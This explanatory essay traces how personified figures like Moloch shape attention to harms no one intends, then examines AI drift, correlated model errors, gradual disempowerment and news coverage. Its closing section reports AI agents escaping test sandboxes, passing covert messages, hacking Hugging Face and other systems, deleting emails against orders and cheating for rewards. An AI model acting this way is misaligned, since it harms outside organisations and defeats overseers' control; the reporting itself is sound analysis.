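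Ginsberg placed the blame inside the mind as well as outside it. In a 1995 talk, transcribed in the Allen Ginsberg Project's *Georgian Court Q & A* (2024), he explained that the Moloch section of *Howl* starts by naming something external and ends with "Moloch within the mind", which he considered the climax of the poem. The poem's coda, reproduced in Poetry Foundation's *Footnote to Howl*, calls almost everything holy, including "the Angel in Moloch".

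Alexander reinterpreted Moloch again. He noted that many commentators take Ginsberg's god to be capitalism, but thought this was only part of it. His own Moloch exists in the incentives people create for each other, not in the mind or in any one institution. A fish farmer who overcomes his own greed and keeps his filter on will still go broke if the other farmers pollute.

Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" retells a joke from the *Principia Discordia*, the scripture of a parody religion. A man complains to a goddess that people everywhere are hurting each other. She asks what is wrong with that, if it's what they want. He says everybody hates it, so she tells them to stop. The joke raises the question of who keeps a result going when nobody wants it. "Moloch" answers that question, and also the tenant in *The Grapes of Wrath* who wants to know whom he can shoot, but it names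 something that has no mind and that nobody can punish. Alexander says this was the purpose, because thinking of the system as an agent makes it more obvious that it isn't one.

He does not keep to this near the end of the essay, where he calls competition and optimisation "blind idiotic processes" but says in the same sentence that they "fully intend" to deny humanity even one galaxy. He also gives Moloch an enemy, Elua, a god of flowers and free love borrowed from a series of fantasy novels. The essay now has a villain, a hero and a war, so a reader could easily forget the example of the lake.

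### The blind idiot god

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, had used a similar device seven years earlier in *An Alien God* (2007). His subject was natural selection, which H. Porter Abbott considers almost impossible to narrate because nobody does the selecting. Yudkowsky complained that people who accept evolution still treat it as a source of purpose. They know that "helpful" genes spread, but forget to ask whom the genes help. He cites the biologist George Williams, who observed that many people think rattlesnakes have rattles to benefit humans.

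Yudkowsky replies that there is no "Evolution Fairy" surveying nature and deciding what would be a good idea. Genes for better rattles spread because snakes that carried them left more descendants. Foxes seem designed to catch rabbits and rabbits to escape foxes, which would be odd work for a single designer but is expected if each population changes separately. Old elephants starve when their last teeth wear out. A kind designer could give them a quick death without reducing the number of their offspring, but with evolution, Yudkowsky writes, "there's no one to argue with".

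Yudkowsky concludes that if evolution were a god, it would be Azathoth, the "blind idiot God" of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, who sits at the centre of the universe and understands nothing. Most personifications give their subject a mind, but this one uses a character best known for lacking one, so it works against the habit of looking for purpose. Even so, he ends by saying that he likes having a creator he can outwit, which implies that the creator thinks.

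Azathoth is a better personification of evolution than Moloch is of the polluted lake, because elephants can't negotiate with natural selection, whereas Steve can talk to the other fish farmers and does so in the story.

### Experiments on markets

Experiments can help answer whether such figures mislead people, and the closest ones concern financial markets. In *Metaphors and the market*, Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006) distinguished agent metaphors, such as "the Nasdaq climbed higher", from object metaphors, such as "the Dow fell through a resistance level". They showed Cornell students the course of the Nasdaq share index on six days, with a commentator's description that used agent metaphors, object metaphors or none. Students then predicted the next day's closing level on a seven-point scale. Economists generally hold that one day's trend doesn't help predict the next day's.

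Morris and colleagues measured how strongly students expected trends to continue by subtracting the students' average forecast after falls from their average forecast after rises. Among students who saw a price chart, the difference was 1.51 points with agent metaphors, 0.55 with object metaphors and 0.42 with plain descriptions. Among those who saw a table of numbers instead, the differences were 1.05, 0.75 and 0.93 respectively, and agent metaphors no longer had a reliable effect.

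Students may have just trusted the commentator. They also guessed what he expected, and agent metaphors affected these guesses much more than they affected the students' own forecasts. Once Morris and colleagues controlled for the guesses, the metaphors had no further significant effect on the forecasts. Morris and colleagues argue that if students were only inferring the commentator's opinion, they would have done so equally with a chart or a table. But for the students' own forecasts, the difference between chart and table was not statistically significant. The paper also gives the number of participants as 64, while its statistical tests imply about 108, so it misreports some detail of the study.

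The same paper contains evidence against the idea that people mostly personify what hurts them. Of 1,454 descriptions of share indices on an American business programme in the first half of 2000, 39% used agent metaphors. Commentators used these more often when prices rose, and were more likely to describe the market as an object when prices fell. This may have more to do with direction than with loss, since climbing suggests a living thing and falling suggests an object, but it still means that everyday descriptions of a crash tend to leave out the agent.

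If agent language makes a process seem likely to continue, calling a coordination failure "Moloch" might lead people to expect it to last. Nobody seems to have tested this with a coordination failure, and a long essay about a demon exposes readers to much more agent language than one word in a market report.

### Diseases with a face

Studies of disease are more favourable to personification. Lili Wang, Maferima Touré-Tillery and Ann McGill (2022), in "The effect of disease anthropomorphism on compliance with health recommendations", described diseases such as Covid-19 and breast cancer as if they were people, for instance by having the disease introduce itself. Across seven studies in the United States and China, this made people more willing to follow health advice. The researchers attribute the effect to people feeling closer to the disease and so more vulnerable to it. Similarly, Hauser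 and Fleming's readers were more inclined to evacuate when they read that a wildfire "ravaged" the land.

The effect may depend on how powerful people feel. In "Gaming with Mr. Slot or Gaming the Slot Machine?" (2011), Sara Kim and Ann McGill found that people who felt powerless saw more risk in a slot machine or skin cancer when it seemed human, while people who felt powerful saw less. On that evidence, portraying a system as a monster should frighten a tenant more than a minister, who may have more power to change it.

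Describing a problem as an enemy can also suggest the wrong kind of action. In "The War on Prevention", David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz (2015) found that describing cancer as an enemy made people less willing to limit harmful habits such as smoking and drinking. Fighting an enemy calls for attack rather than restraint. Their 2020 follow-up found that battle metaphors also made people more fatalistic about preventing cancer. The fish farmers need restraint too, so calling for a war against Moloch could be a poor way to get them to filter their waste. But the comparison may not carry over, because habits like smoking mostly affect the person who has them, whereas a farmer's waste affects everyone else.

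### Who profits, and who decides

Critics can object that the figure of Moloch hides people who profit from a bad arrangement or have the power to change it. Alexander's farms are identical, so none has more influence or does better from a polluted lake than the others, but real cases are seldom like that. One of the fourteen examples in his essay is corporate welfare, the roughly $100 billion a year in subsidies and favours that he says American governments give to businesses. Officials who oppose it risk losing campaign donations to rivals who don't. But the companies that receive the money, which a reporter could identify, are better off, so the outcome isn't worse for everyone.

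*The Non-Libertarian FAQ* calls the collapse of the cod fishery off Newfoundland the best-known real case of the fish-farm problem, and says that strict government quotas could have saved it. But Canada had set quotas since the 1970s. Its scientists overestimated the number of cod for years, and when they advised a drastic cut for 1989, the fisheries minister allowed almost twice the catch they recommended. The government closed the fishery in 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their work. Competition for fish contributed to the collapse, but so did the scientists' overestimates and the decision of a minister who had the power to set a lower limit.

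Alexander can reply that he acknowledges that business owners are sometimes greedy. He argues that in a sufficiently competitive industry, a kind owner who raised wages would lose out to harsher rivals. A minister who cuts a fishing quota likewise risks losing votes in fishing towns. These examples explain the pressure on owners and ministers but don't establish that they had no choice, and the name "Moloch" makes that distinction harder to see.

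### Different traps, different ways out

*Moloch Hasn't Won*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises Alexander's fourteen examples as situations in which people can get stuck in bad equilibria, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The examples include arms races, cancer, unreliable scientific methods and competition between parents for houses near good schools.

These problems don't all have the same solution, and cancer cells can't make an agreement at all. Before the list, Alexander describes an imaginary country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses. Everyone hates the rule and obeys it out of fear of the others. If they could all agree to stop at the same time, nobody would have a reason to start again. The fish farmers could all agree to switch on their filters, but each would then have a reason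 to switch his off. The farmers need a way to detect and punish cheating, while the citizens mainly need a trustworthy signal to stop.

Economists often also conclude that somebody should own shared resources. Alexander chose fish farms to rule out this solution, since waste drifts across any boundary between private plots. But a single owner of the whole lake would earn $700,000 a month with filters and nothing without them, so they would install them. The other farmers might then have to worry about the rents this owner charged.

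### Whether the figure breeds fatalism

If a god causes the trouble, resistance may seem pointless. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, calls Alexander too pessimistic and says the outlook improves if one assumes people are 95% selfish instead of 100%.

This would not be enough by itself on the lake. If 50 of the thousand farmers filtered out of kindness, each would lose $250 a month and the other 950 would each earn $50. Suppose instead that every farmer cares a little about the others, valuing a dollar of theirs at five cents of his own. He would still disconnect his filter, because that gains him $299 and costs his neighbours $999 in total. He would keep it on only if he valued their dollar at 30 cents or more. A few unselfish people could make a bigger difference by inspecting other farms than by filtering their own.

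Alexander's essay also gives reasons for hope. It lists things that keep competition from destroying everything people value, such as spare resources, the need to please customers and voters, and enforced agreements. He counts friendships, guilds and social codes among the enforcers. But he expects technology to weaken these restraints, a worry that researchers now discuss as gradual disempowerment. His final remedy is a superintelligent machine that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress every competitor. That remedy matches the scale of the enemy he describes, but is far more than a problem like a leaking filter needs.

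Some readers have responded to the figure with concern rather than fatalism. The blogger kylescot recalls in *But actually, egregores* that personifying these processes as a "Big Bad" made him take them more seriously, including his own use of social media, even where everyone involved meant well. This is one enthusiastic reader's experience, and no experiment has measured how common it is.

### Fishers who made their own rules

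The FAQ answers "Empirically, no" to the objection that the farmers would keep a voluntary pact. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades collecting evidence that groups often do keep such pacts, and shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she studied fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems shared by groups of 50 to 15,000 people. Some of their arrangements had lasted for centuries.

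One of her cases is the coastal fishery at Alanya, in Turkey. By the early 1970s, about a hundred local fishers were fighting over the best places to set their nets. They worked out a system through about ten years of trial and error. Each September they listed the licensed fishers and the fishing spots, spaced so that nets in one would not block fish from the next, and drew lots for the starting positions. Every day until January each boat moved one spot east, and after that one spot west, so everyone got a turn at the good places. Cheating was easy to notice, because anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the fisher whose day it was.

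Groups that succeeded tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that users could help change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences. On Alexander's lake, a fine of more than $299 a month would make polluting unprofitable if inspectors caught every polluter. If they caught one in five, the fine would have to exceed $1,495. Inspections that cost each farm $10 a month would still leave everyone with $690 instead of nothing.

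In "Covenants with and without a Sword" (1992), Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested such arrangements in the laboratory. Groups of eight students could invest in a shared resource whose returns fell as total investment rose. Groups that could not communicate earned about a fifth of the possible profit. Those that could talk repeatedly earned almost three quarters, although their agreements were not binding. Groups that talked once and then chose their own system of fines earned about 90%, even after paying the system's costs.

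Alexander is right that an agreement usually needs enforcement, since Ostrom's fishers and students punished cheats too. But her evidence contradicts the FAQ on who has to enforce it. She warned against using the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of such problems, as a metaphor for real communities, because fishers, unlike the prisoners, can sometimes change the rules of their situation.

People who share a resource don't always manage to agree on rules for using it. Ostrom described Turkish fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir where large numbers of competing boats, including trawlers, had no effective common rules and overfished. Agreement is harder when the users are whole countries, as with climate change, because no court can make them all pay a fine. For climate change, Ostrom proposed starting with cities, regions and groups of countries instead of waiting for a single global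 authority.

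## AI failures without an agent, and the attention they receive

On the polluted lake in Scott Alexander's example, every farmer acts sensibly and all of them lose money. AI systems can cause harm in much the same way. An agentless AI failure is harm involving AI that neither a person nor the system intended. Researchers have measured two forms, drift and correlated error. Some also worry about a slower, much larger form, in which people lose their influence over the economy and government.

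### Models that stay the same while the world changes

A machine-learning model finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. Its performance can decline because the world has changed since its training, a problem called drift. In "covariate drift", the inputs change, as when a hospital starts to see older patients. In "concept drift", the link between inputs and outcomes changes. A fever and a cough often meant something different in April 2020 than a year earlier, so a model trained on 2019 data could misjudge patients with the same recorded symptoms. Some specialists use "concept drift" for any loss of performance.

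In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used program that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the program, made by the software company Epic, had begun to raise false alarms because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients.

Some AI failures are harder to notice than false alarms. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured one in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*. They used 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 to build a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital near Perth, Australia, will admit, then ran it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The usual measure of such a model is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who was admitted gets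 a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who wasn't. It rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875, but the forecast of how many beds the hospital would need went from almost exactly right to wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day.

Both results can be true because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. The hospital saw about 208 emergency patients a day and admitted about 30% of them. If every predicted chance of admission were a tenth too high, the ranking wouldn't change, but the forecast would be about six beds too high. The original figure does overstate the model's performance, since Williams and colleagues measured it on the data they had used to build the model. Retraining every six months cut the average error to about four beds, though the error still grew over the years. The study was a simulation on old records, so no patient waited for a bed because of its errors.

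*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems that doctors were using in a large healthcare organisation. All four performed worse than they had in testing, although nobody had retrained them or changed their settings. The decline was more closely associated with changes in how staff worked and recorded data than with changes in the patients. For example, a clinic that redesigns a form may stop recording something a model relies on. Missing and late data gave an early warning, while checks against patients' outcomes came later because staff took time to record those outcomes. A story would be unlikely to cast the person who redesigned the form as a villain, since that person may not even know the model exists.

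Drift is common but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* reports that Vela and colleagues found a decline over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations, but warns against reading this as the share of medical AI tools that will get worse. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the scores of fraud-detection models fell by 24% to 30% over four successive periods. Retraining helped there too, but did not stop the decline.

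Even specialists give less attention to improving AI systems after deployment than to planning them. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a review of frameworks for introducing AI into healthcare, in which 84% covered planning and only 24% covered improvement after deployment. These specialists presumably don't need a villain to stay interested, so something else must explain part of the gap.

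### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Suppose a company has two AI models check every invoice, and each gives the wrong verdict on 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of invoices. Correlated error means that they fail on the same cases more often than chance would produce. If each is wrong with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their mistakes, then

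probability that both are wrong = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

Each model scores 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, so its average score is *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both models are wrong minus *p*², and the correlation is that covariance divided by the variance. Rearranging gives the formula.

With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. In 1,000 invoices, both models would be wrong about 55 times instead of 10. When one model made a mistake, the other would also make one 55% of the time. At *r* = 1, both models would always be wrong on the same invoices, so the second would add no protection.

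Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan started the current debate about this with "Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (2021). The title borrows a term from farming, where a region that plants one variety of a crop can lose all of it to one disease. In their mathematical model, employers choose between a shared algorithm for ranking candidates and their own judgement, which is less accurate but independent. The result is a coordination failure, like the fish farms. Each employer can do better by choosing the algorithm, yet together they may hire worse people than if all had used their own judgement, because a second employer with the same ranking adds no new information about the candidates.

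Sharing data can have a similar effect. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes models that are accurate overall but all reject the same qualified people, because the models' shared data include nobody like those people. If one loan applicant in 1,000 has an unusual work history but repays reliably, a random set of 1,000 past records has a 37% chance of including no such person. The chance that five banks all lack such a person in their data is 0.7% if each bank collects its own set, but 37% if they share one.

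In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models give the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

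The *r* in the formula measures how strongly two models tend to fail on the same questions, while the 60% is how often they give the same wrong answer when both fail. Both matter to someone who uses one model to check another, because different answers at least reveal that one of the models is wrong. If both models are wrong on the same 5.5% of questions and agree in 60% of those cases, they will jointly endorse a wrong answer on 3.3% of all questions. Two independent models that guess among three wrong options would do so on 0.33%.

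Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants whose CVs its language model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Some of them were probably poor matches whom any sensible recruiter would have rejected, so the 20% isn't a count of mistakes.

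Random guessing is also a lenient baseline, because some wrong answers attract nearly everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. They compared all 703 pairs of 38 models on ten benchmarks and still found more shared wrong answers than chance would produce.

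Researchers tested whether two kinds of difference between models protect against shared mistakes. The first was a difference in meaning, or whether two models write different things when they answer the same open-ended prompts. This had no clear link with shared mistakes. The second was a difference in the underlying patterns of the text, which they estimated with a file compressor, because a compressor can store two texts that share many patterns in little more space than one of them needs. Pairs whose texts had less in common by this measure made fewer of the same mistakes on all ten benchmarks, but the result was clear enough to rule out no link on only four. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared error fell from 0.17 among the most similar pairs to 0.09 among the least similar. Choosing models that differ in this way might therefore reduce shared mistakes, but it would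 not eliminate them.

AI forecasts have the same weakness. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 yes-or-no questions about events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The study found no sign that the models' errors had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus, but it was too small to detect a modest effect. Those people also made better forecasts than the models.

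### Losing influence by degrees

The slowest agentless failure that researchers discuss is hypothetical. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI systems did most of the work, companies would have less reason to care what workers want, and people without wages would have less money to influence what companies make. A state that taxed AI profits instead of earnings would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

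The argument doesn't require any AI to seek power. Firms that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to firms that didn't, as Alexander's kind employer loses to harsher rivals. In the milder version, people stay rich and the economy grows quickly, so the usual statistics look excellent while human influence shrinks. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

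The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a related danger "accumulative" risk, as opposed to the "decisive" risk of one sudden catastrophe. Smaller harms build up and reinforce each other: manipulation, weaker security, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Eventually a society that could have coped with any one of them collapses.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. Workers, voters and governments also push back, and new technologies have often provoked conflicts that changed how people used them. Jedlička expects people to respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does, so expecting powerful AI could cause upheaval before it arrives.

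The objection is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, making resistance harder. This explains why resistance might fail but doesn't show that it would. The disagreement depends partly on attention, because people can't resist a loss of influence they haven't noticed.

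### What the explanations for villains predict

If villains make a harm easier to tell stories about and make it seem worse, failures without a villain should receive less attention. This suggests four predictions, but none is well supported.

| Prediction for agentless AI failures | Main support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| They produce fewer stories | Posts about climate policy got far more retweets when they had a villain, and plots are easier to build around a culprit | Nobody assigned villains to posts at random, and malice did not help stories survive in the retelling experiment that varied it |
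| People judge the harm to be smaller | People overestimated the losses from a deliberate water shortage | People judged the losses from a drought almost correctly |
| Blame falls on the nearest user | Early reports blamed operators at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl | These are selected cases, and in an experiment people did blame a car's software when it alone had erred |
| Attention comes only after a sudden event | Covid-19 and the ozone hole caused alarm quickly, while road deaths do not | These are a few cases that differ in many other ways |

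The prediction about how people judge harm is especially weak. Participants judged the drought's harm accurately, but they had just seen a list of losses. People affected by drift are unlikely to receive such a list, so the result may not carry over to AI. No published experiment seems to have described the same AI failure with and without an intention behind it.

The prediction about sudden events is too strong if one takes "only" literally. For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a risk-scoring algorithm. This came to light through the persistent work of journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament, not through a single event, and the government resigned in January 2021. However, the case is only partly agentless, because officials made the accusations deliberately.

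People may also notice a failure with no agent behind it and blame someone anyway. A qualified applicant rejected by twenty out of twenty firms might reasonably suspect a blacklist, since shared errors in CV-screening software are hard to imagine and even harder to see. If Willard and Russell-Wilks are right that people turn to minds when they lack a better explanation, such errors should lead some people to make false accusations and others to say nothing. Anyone counting news reports would class those accusations as stories about malice.

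### What people notice

The best recent survey fits these predictions only in part. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) questioned 960 Americans in August 2025 about an imaginary chatbot called Waso for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios, such as a user asking Waso for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy. Half read only what the user was doing and then described something that might go wrong.

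Participants mentioned poor output in about 28% of their answers and made-up information in about 27%. They rarely mentioned problems that arise earlier, when companies design and release a system, such as how the companies collect data or whether they explain the system's limits.

Whether users can see a failure in front of them explains this pattern better than whether somebody intended it. Made-up information was near the top of the list even though it has no villain, and participants rarely mentioned malicious use. The design may have contributed, since most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, and few people picture themselves as the criminal. The sample was also unusual in that 93% of participants already used generative AI.

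People who didn't use AI mentioned data collection more often. One wrote that the technology was built on the theft of intellectual property. Perhaps a hidden failure is easier to notice once someone can describe it as a crime, though one comment is very weak evidence for that.

The survey doesn't support the prediction about blame. When Li and colleagues asked who should deal with the possible harms, 48.9% of participants named governments or regulators, 46.7% named AI companies and 11.6% named end users. But people can think that a regulator should prevent a problem and still blame the user when it occurs. Participants were also thinking about AI in general, whereas operators have tended to take the blame for accidents in which a particular person was at the controls. Earlier studies that Li and colleagues cite had mixed results. In one, people mostly blamed developers or users for harm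 done by algorithms, and in another they assigned more responsibility to governments and individuals than to corporations.

None of the scenarios involved drift or correlated error. Li and colleagues left out AI's heavy use of resources because it seldom shows up in a single interaction with a chatbot. Drift and correlated error seldom do either, so this kind of survey is badly suited to finding out whether people notice them. Participants raised the environment unprompted in 11.6% of their answers about AI's overall impact, and job losses in 12.8%, so they had evidently heard about these two slow harms that hardly anyone intends.

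### What the news covers

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 12,385 online articles that reported harm from AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to sort the harms into seven categories and checked a sample of its work by hand. An article could fall into several categories. These were the two largest:

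| Country | Articles on malicious use | Articles on social, economic and environmental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 38.6% | 34.5% |
| India | 34.5% | 28.9% |
| Israel | 34.9% | 25.1% |
| South Africa | 32.5% | 44.6% |
| United Kingdom | 38.0% | 36.8% |
| United States | 31.1% | 37.3% |

Malicious use came first in four countries, as the prediction about stories would suggest. But harms such as inequality and pollution were close behind, and came first in the United States and South Africa. Journalists can therefore write about harm that nobody intended. They may still cast a company as the villain when they do, but this count wouldn't show that, because Allaham and colleagues recorded the kind of harm each article reported, not how the journalist told the story.

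The category closest to gradual disempowerment, relying too much on AI and losing control over one's own decisions, received the least coverage of the seven, appearing in about 9% of articles overall. This fits the prediction, but coverage could also be low because such harm was still rare in 2024 or hard for reporters to document. Drift belongs in the category for safety failures and limitations, which accounted for 20% of American articles. That category also includes warnings that AI could escape human control and wipe out humanity, so the 20% figure is weak evidence of how much coverage drift received.

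Even in coverage of malicious use, outlets chose villains to suit their readers. American right-wing outlets had the highest share of articles on the subject, 43.1%, and wrote about officials who used AI to push a left-wing agenda, while left-wing outlets wrote about the far right using AI to spread extremism. These choices resemble the "devil shift" between political opponents.

More recent counts come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that runs a public monitor of AI incidents. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts news reports into 14 themes, some with a growing share of coverage, some with a declining share, and some that come and go. A theme's share can shrink even as the number of stories about it grows. If reports on a subject rise from 100 out of 500 to 150 out of 1,500, its share falls from 20% to 10%. The total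 number of reports is growing, though the OECD said in a conference presentation that incidents made up a stable proportion of all news events about AI.

The trend TIME reports fits the prediction about stories better. Reports of malicious use have grown the most, to eight times their 2022 level, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. But scams and deepfakes have become much easier to produce since 2022, so the rise may simply reflect more crime. Reports about harmful relationships between people and AI systems have also increased, including cases in which chatbots appeared to reinforce a user's delusions. Those cases seldom have a villain, but an identifiable victim with a family may be enough for a story.

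### Slow harms compared with harms without a villain

AI failures without an agent could get little attention for reasons other than the lack of a villain. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that harms which build up through everyday use are hard to see, attribute and measure. They imagine someone who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is kind and reasonable, so there is no shocking message to publish, but over several months the person may become more isolated. The person may also have turned to the assistant because they were already lonely, so it is unclear whether the assistant caused the isolation. Researchers would have to follow many users for a long time and decide in advance what counts as harm.

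This position paper has no data on how much attention such harms receive, but its explanation is at least as plausible as the one about villains. The two are hard to separate because failures that nobody intended also tend to be slow and hidden. A few cases outside AI do separate them. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights. Nobody intended it, yet it led the news around the world. Smoking had real culprits, the tobacco companies that hid the danger, but it killed people slowly, and exposing the companies took decades. In both cases, speed and visibility seem to have mattered more than malice, although anti-smoking campaigners made good use of a villain once they had one.

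Drift fits the account by Li, Jiang and Liu well. A manager who runs short of beds can blame a busy winter, and the records that would reveal the model's error often arrive late. Correlated error fits less well because it isn't slow. Several models can reject the same person on the same afternoon. The problem is hard to notice because each applicant sees only their own rejections, and each firm sees only its own model, which may be very accurate. Anyone who can compare the models' outputs can measure the problem quickly, as Kim and colleagues did with public data.

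If the explanation about visibility is right, publishing such comparisons should attract attention even without a culprit, but it should make little difference if the main obstacle is the lack of a villain. An editor could test this by giving different readers different versions of the same report. The versions would differ in whether a company had known about the shared errors, and in whether the harm appeared as a statistic or as one applicant's twenty rejections.

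### Why counting stories cannot show neglect

A failure is neglected if it gets less attention than its harm warrants, so counting stories can't show neglect without a measure of the harm. Suppose newspapers print 400 reports about AI scams and 20 about drift. If scams cost people $400 million and drift costs them $20 million, coverage is proportional to harm. If each costs $400 million, drift gets one twentieth of the coverage for the same damage.

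Lists of AI incidents can't supply the missing figure, because their compilers take most of the entries from the news. The OECD's monitor searches more than 150,000 articles a day for incidents, and according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the incidents it finds are probably only a subset of the total. Using such a list to check whether the news neglects drift would amount to comparing the news with itself. A list also counts a fake celebrity photograph and a fatal misdiagnosis as one incident each.

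The search for articles adds another bias. Allaham and colleagues searched with 40 keywords about AI, most taken from New York Times articles and the rest from coverage of known AI incidents. A local report about patients waiting in corridors would not match those keywords if the reporter didn't know an outdated model had helped plan the beds. The researchers' software could also read only 17.5% of the pages it tried, because many had disappeared or required a subscription.

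A better comparison would start with AI systems instead of news stories. Researchers could randomly sample the models in use at hospitals, banks and employers, check each model's predictions against what later happened, and estimate the damage before looking up how often the press had mentioned the model. Most hospitals keep records of admissions, so a study like the one near Perth could measure a forecast's error in beds. Researchers would still have to work out how much a forecast that is wrong by seven beds a day harms patients.

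## Whether rogue-AI stories help or hurt attention to agentless failures

Until recently, machines that turned on their makers existed mainly in fiction. Fortune (2026) declared in March that rogue AI was "no longer hypothetical", after three incidents in three weeks. In one of them, an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, deleted a Meta safety director's emails while she repeatedly ordered it to stop. Later that year, several companies disclosed larger incidents in which their agents had broken out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

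In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and data. Anthropic then reported that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta reported one such case, according to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026). In September, the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

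The AIs in rogue-AI stories pursue goals, unlike a model that drifts. These stories could still affect how much attention people give to failures with no agent behind them. They could reduce it by using up the attention people have for AI, or increase it by making people ask what else goes wrong with AI.

### One break-in, three causes

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's account of the best-known case. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages and get online. Some broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and the next day connected it to the break-in.

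One version of this story is about a disobedient machine. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that their actions were probably unauthorised, and then carried on. In that version, the remedy is to change the machine or contain it more securely. OpenAI stopped using the research model that was mainly responsible, began training its models to stop when a task is impossible, and strengthened the isolation of its tests.

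"Disobedient" is not quite the right word, though. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software, and they also broke into software they weren't supposed to. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what researchers intended, which sounds more like excessive persistence than rebellion. Some agents read the messages and refused to take part, which doesn't fit a story about a machine uprising.

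The second version is about a reckless company. Bitdefender, which sells security software, argued that people should hold OpenAI, not the AI, accountable for the attack because the company had failed to isolate its test. OpenAI's own account supports this. The company ran these tests without its usual monitoring and without safeguards that its public products have. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

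This version can also include a cover-up. OpenAI's agents attacked a German wiki, and the company confirmed the attack only after Reuters reported it, according to another Fortune article (2026). Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, and OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. A reporter can therefore expose this villain, and the obvious remedies are fines, liability and a duty to disclose.

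The third version follows permissions and incentives:

1. During training in May and June, agents sometimes earned rewards by cheating, which made later cheating more likely.
2. The agents shared a service for installing software, and that service was connected to the internet.
3. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the service to exchange messages. The leaders who dealt with a breakdown of the service in early July did not know how much this mattered. Their staff repaired it, and testing resumed.
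4. The July test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible.
5. OpenAI used weaker safeguards because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

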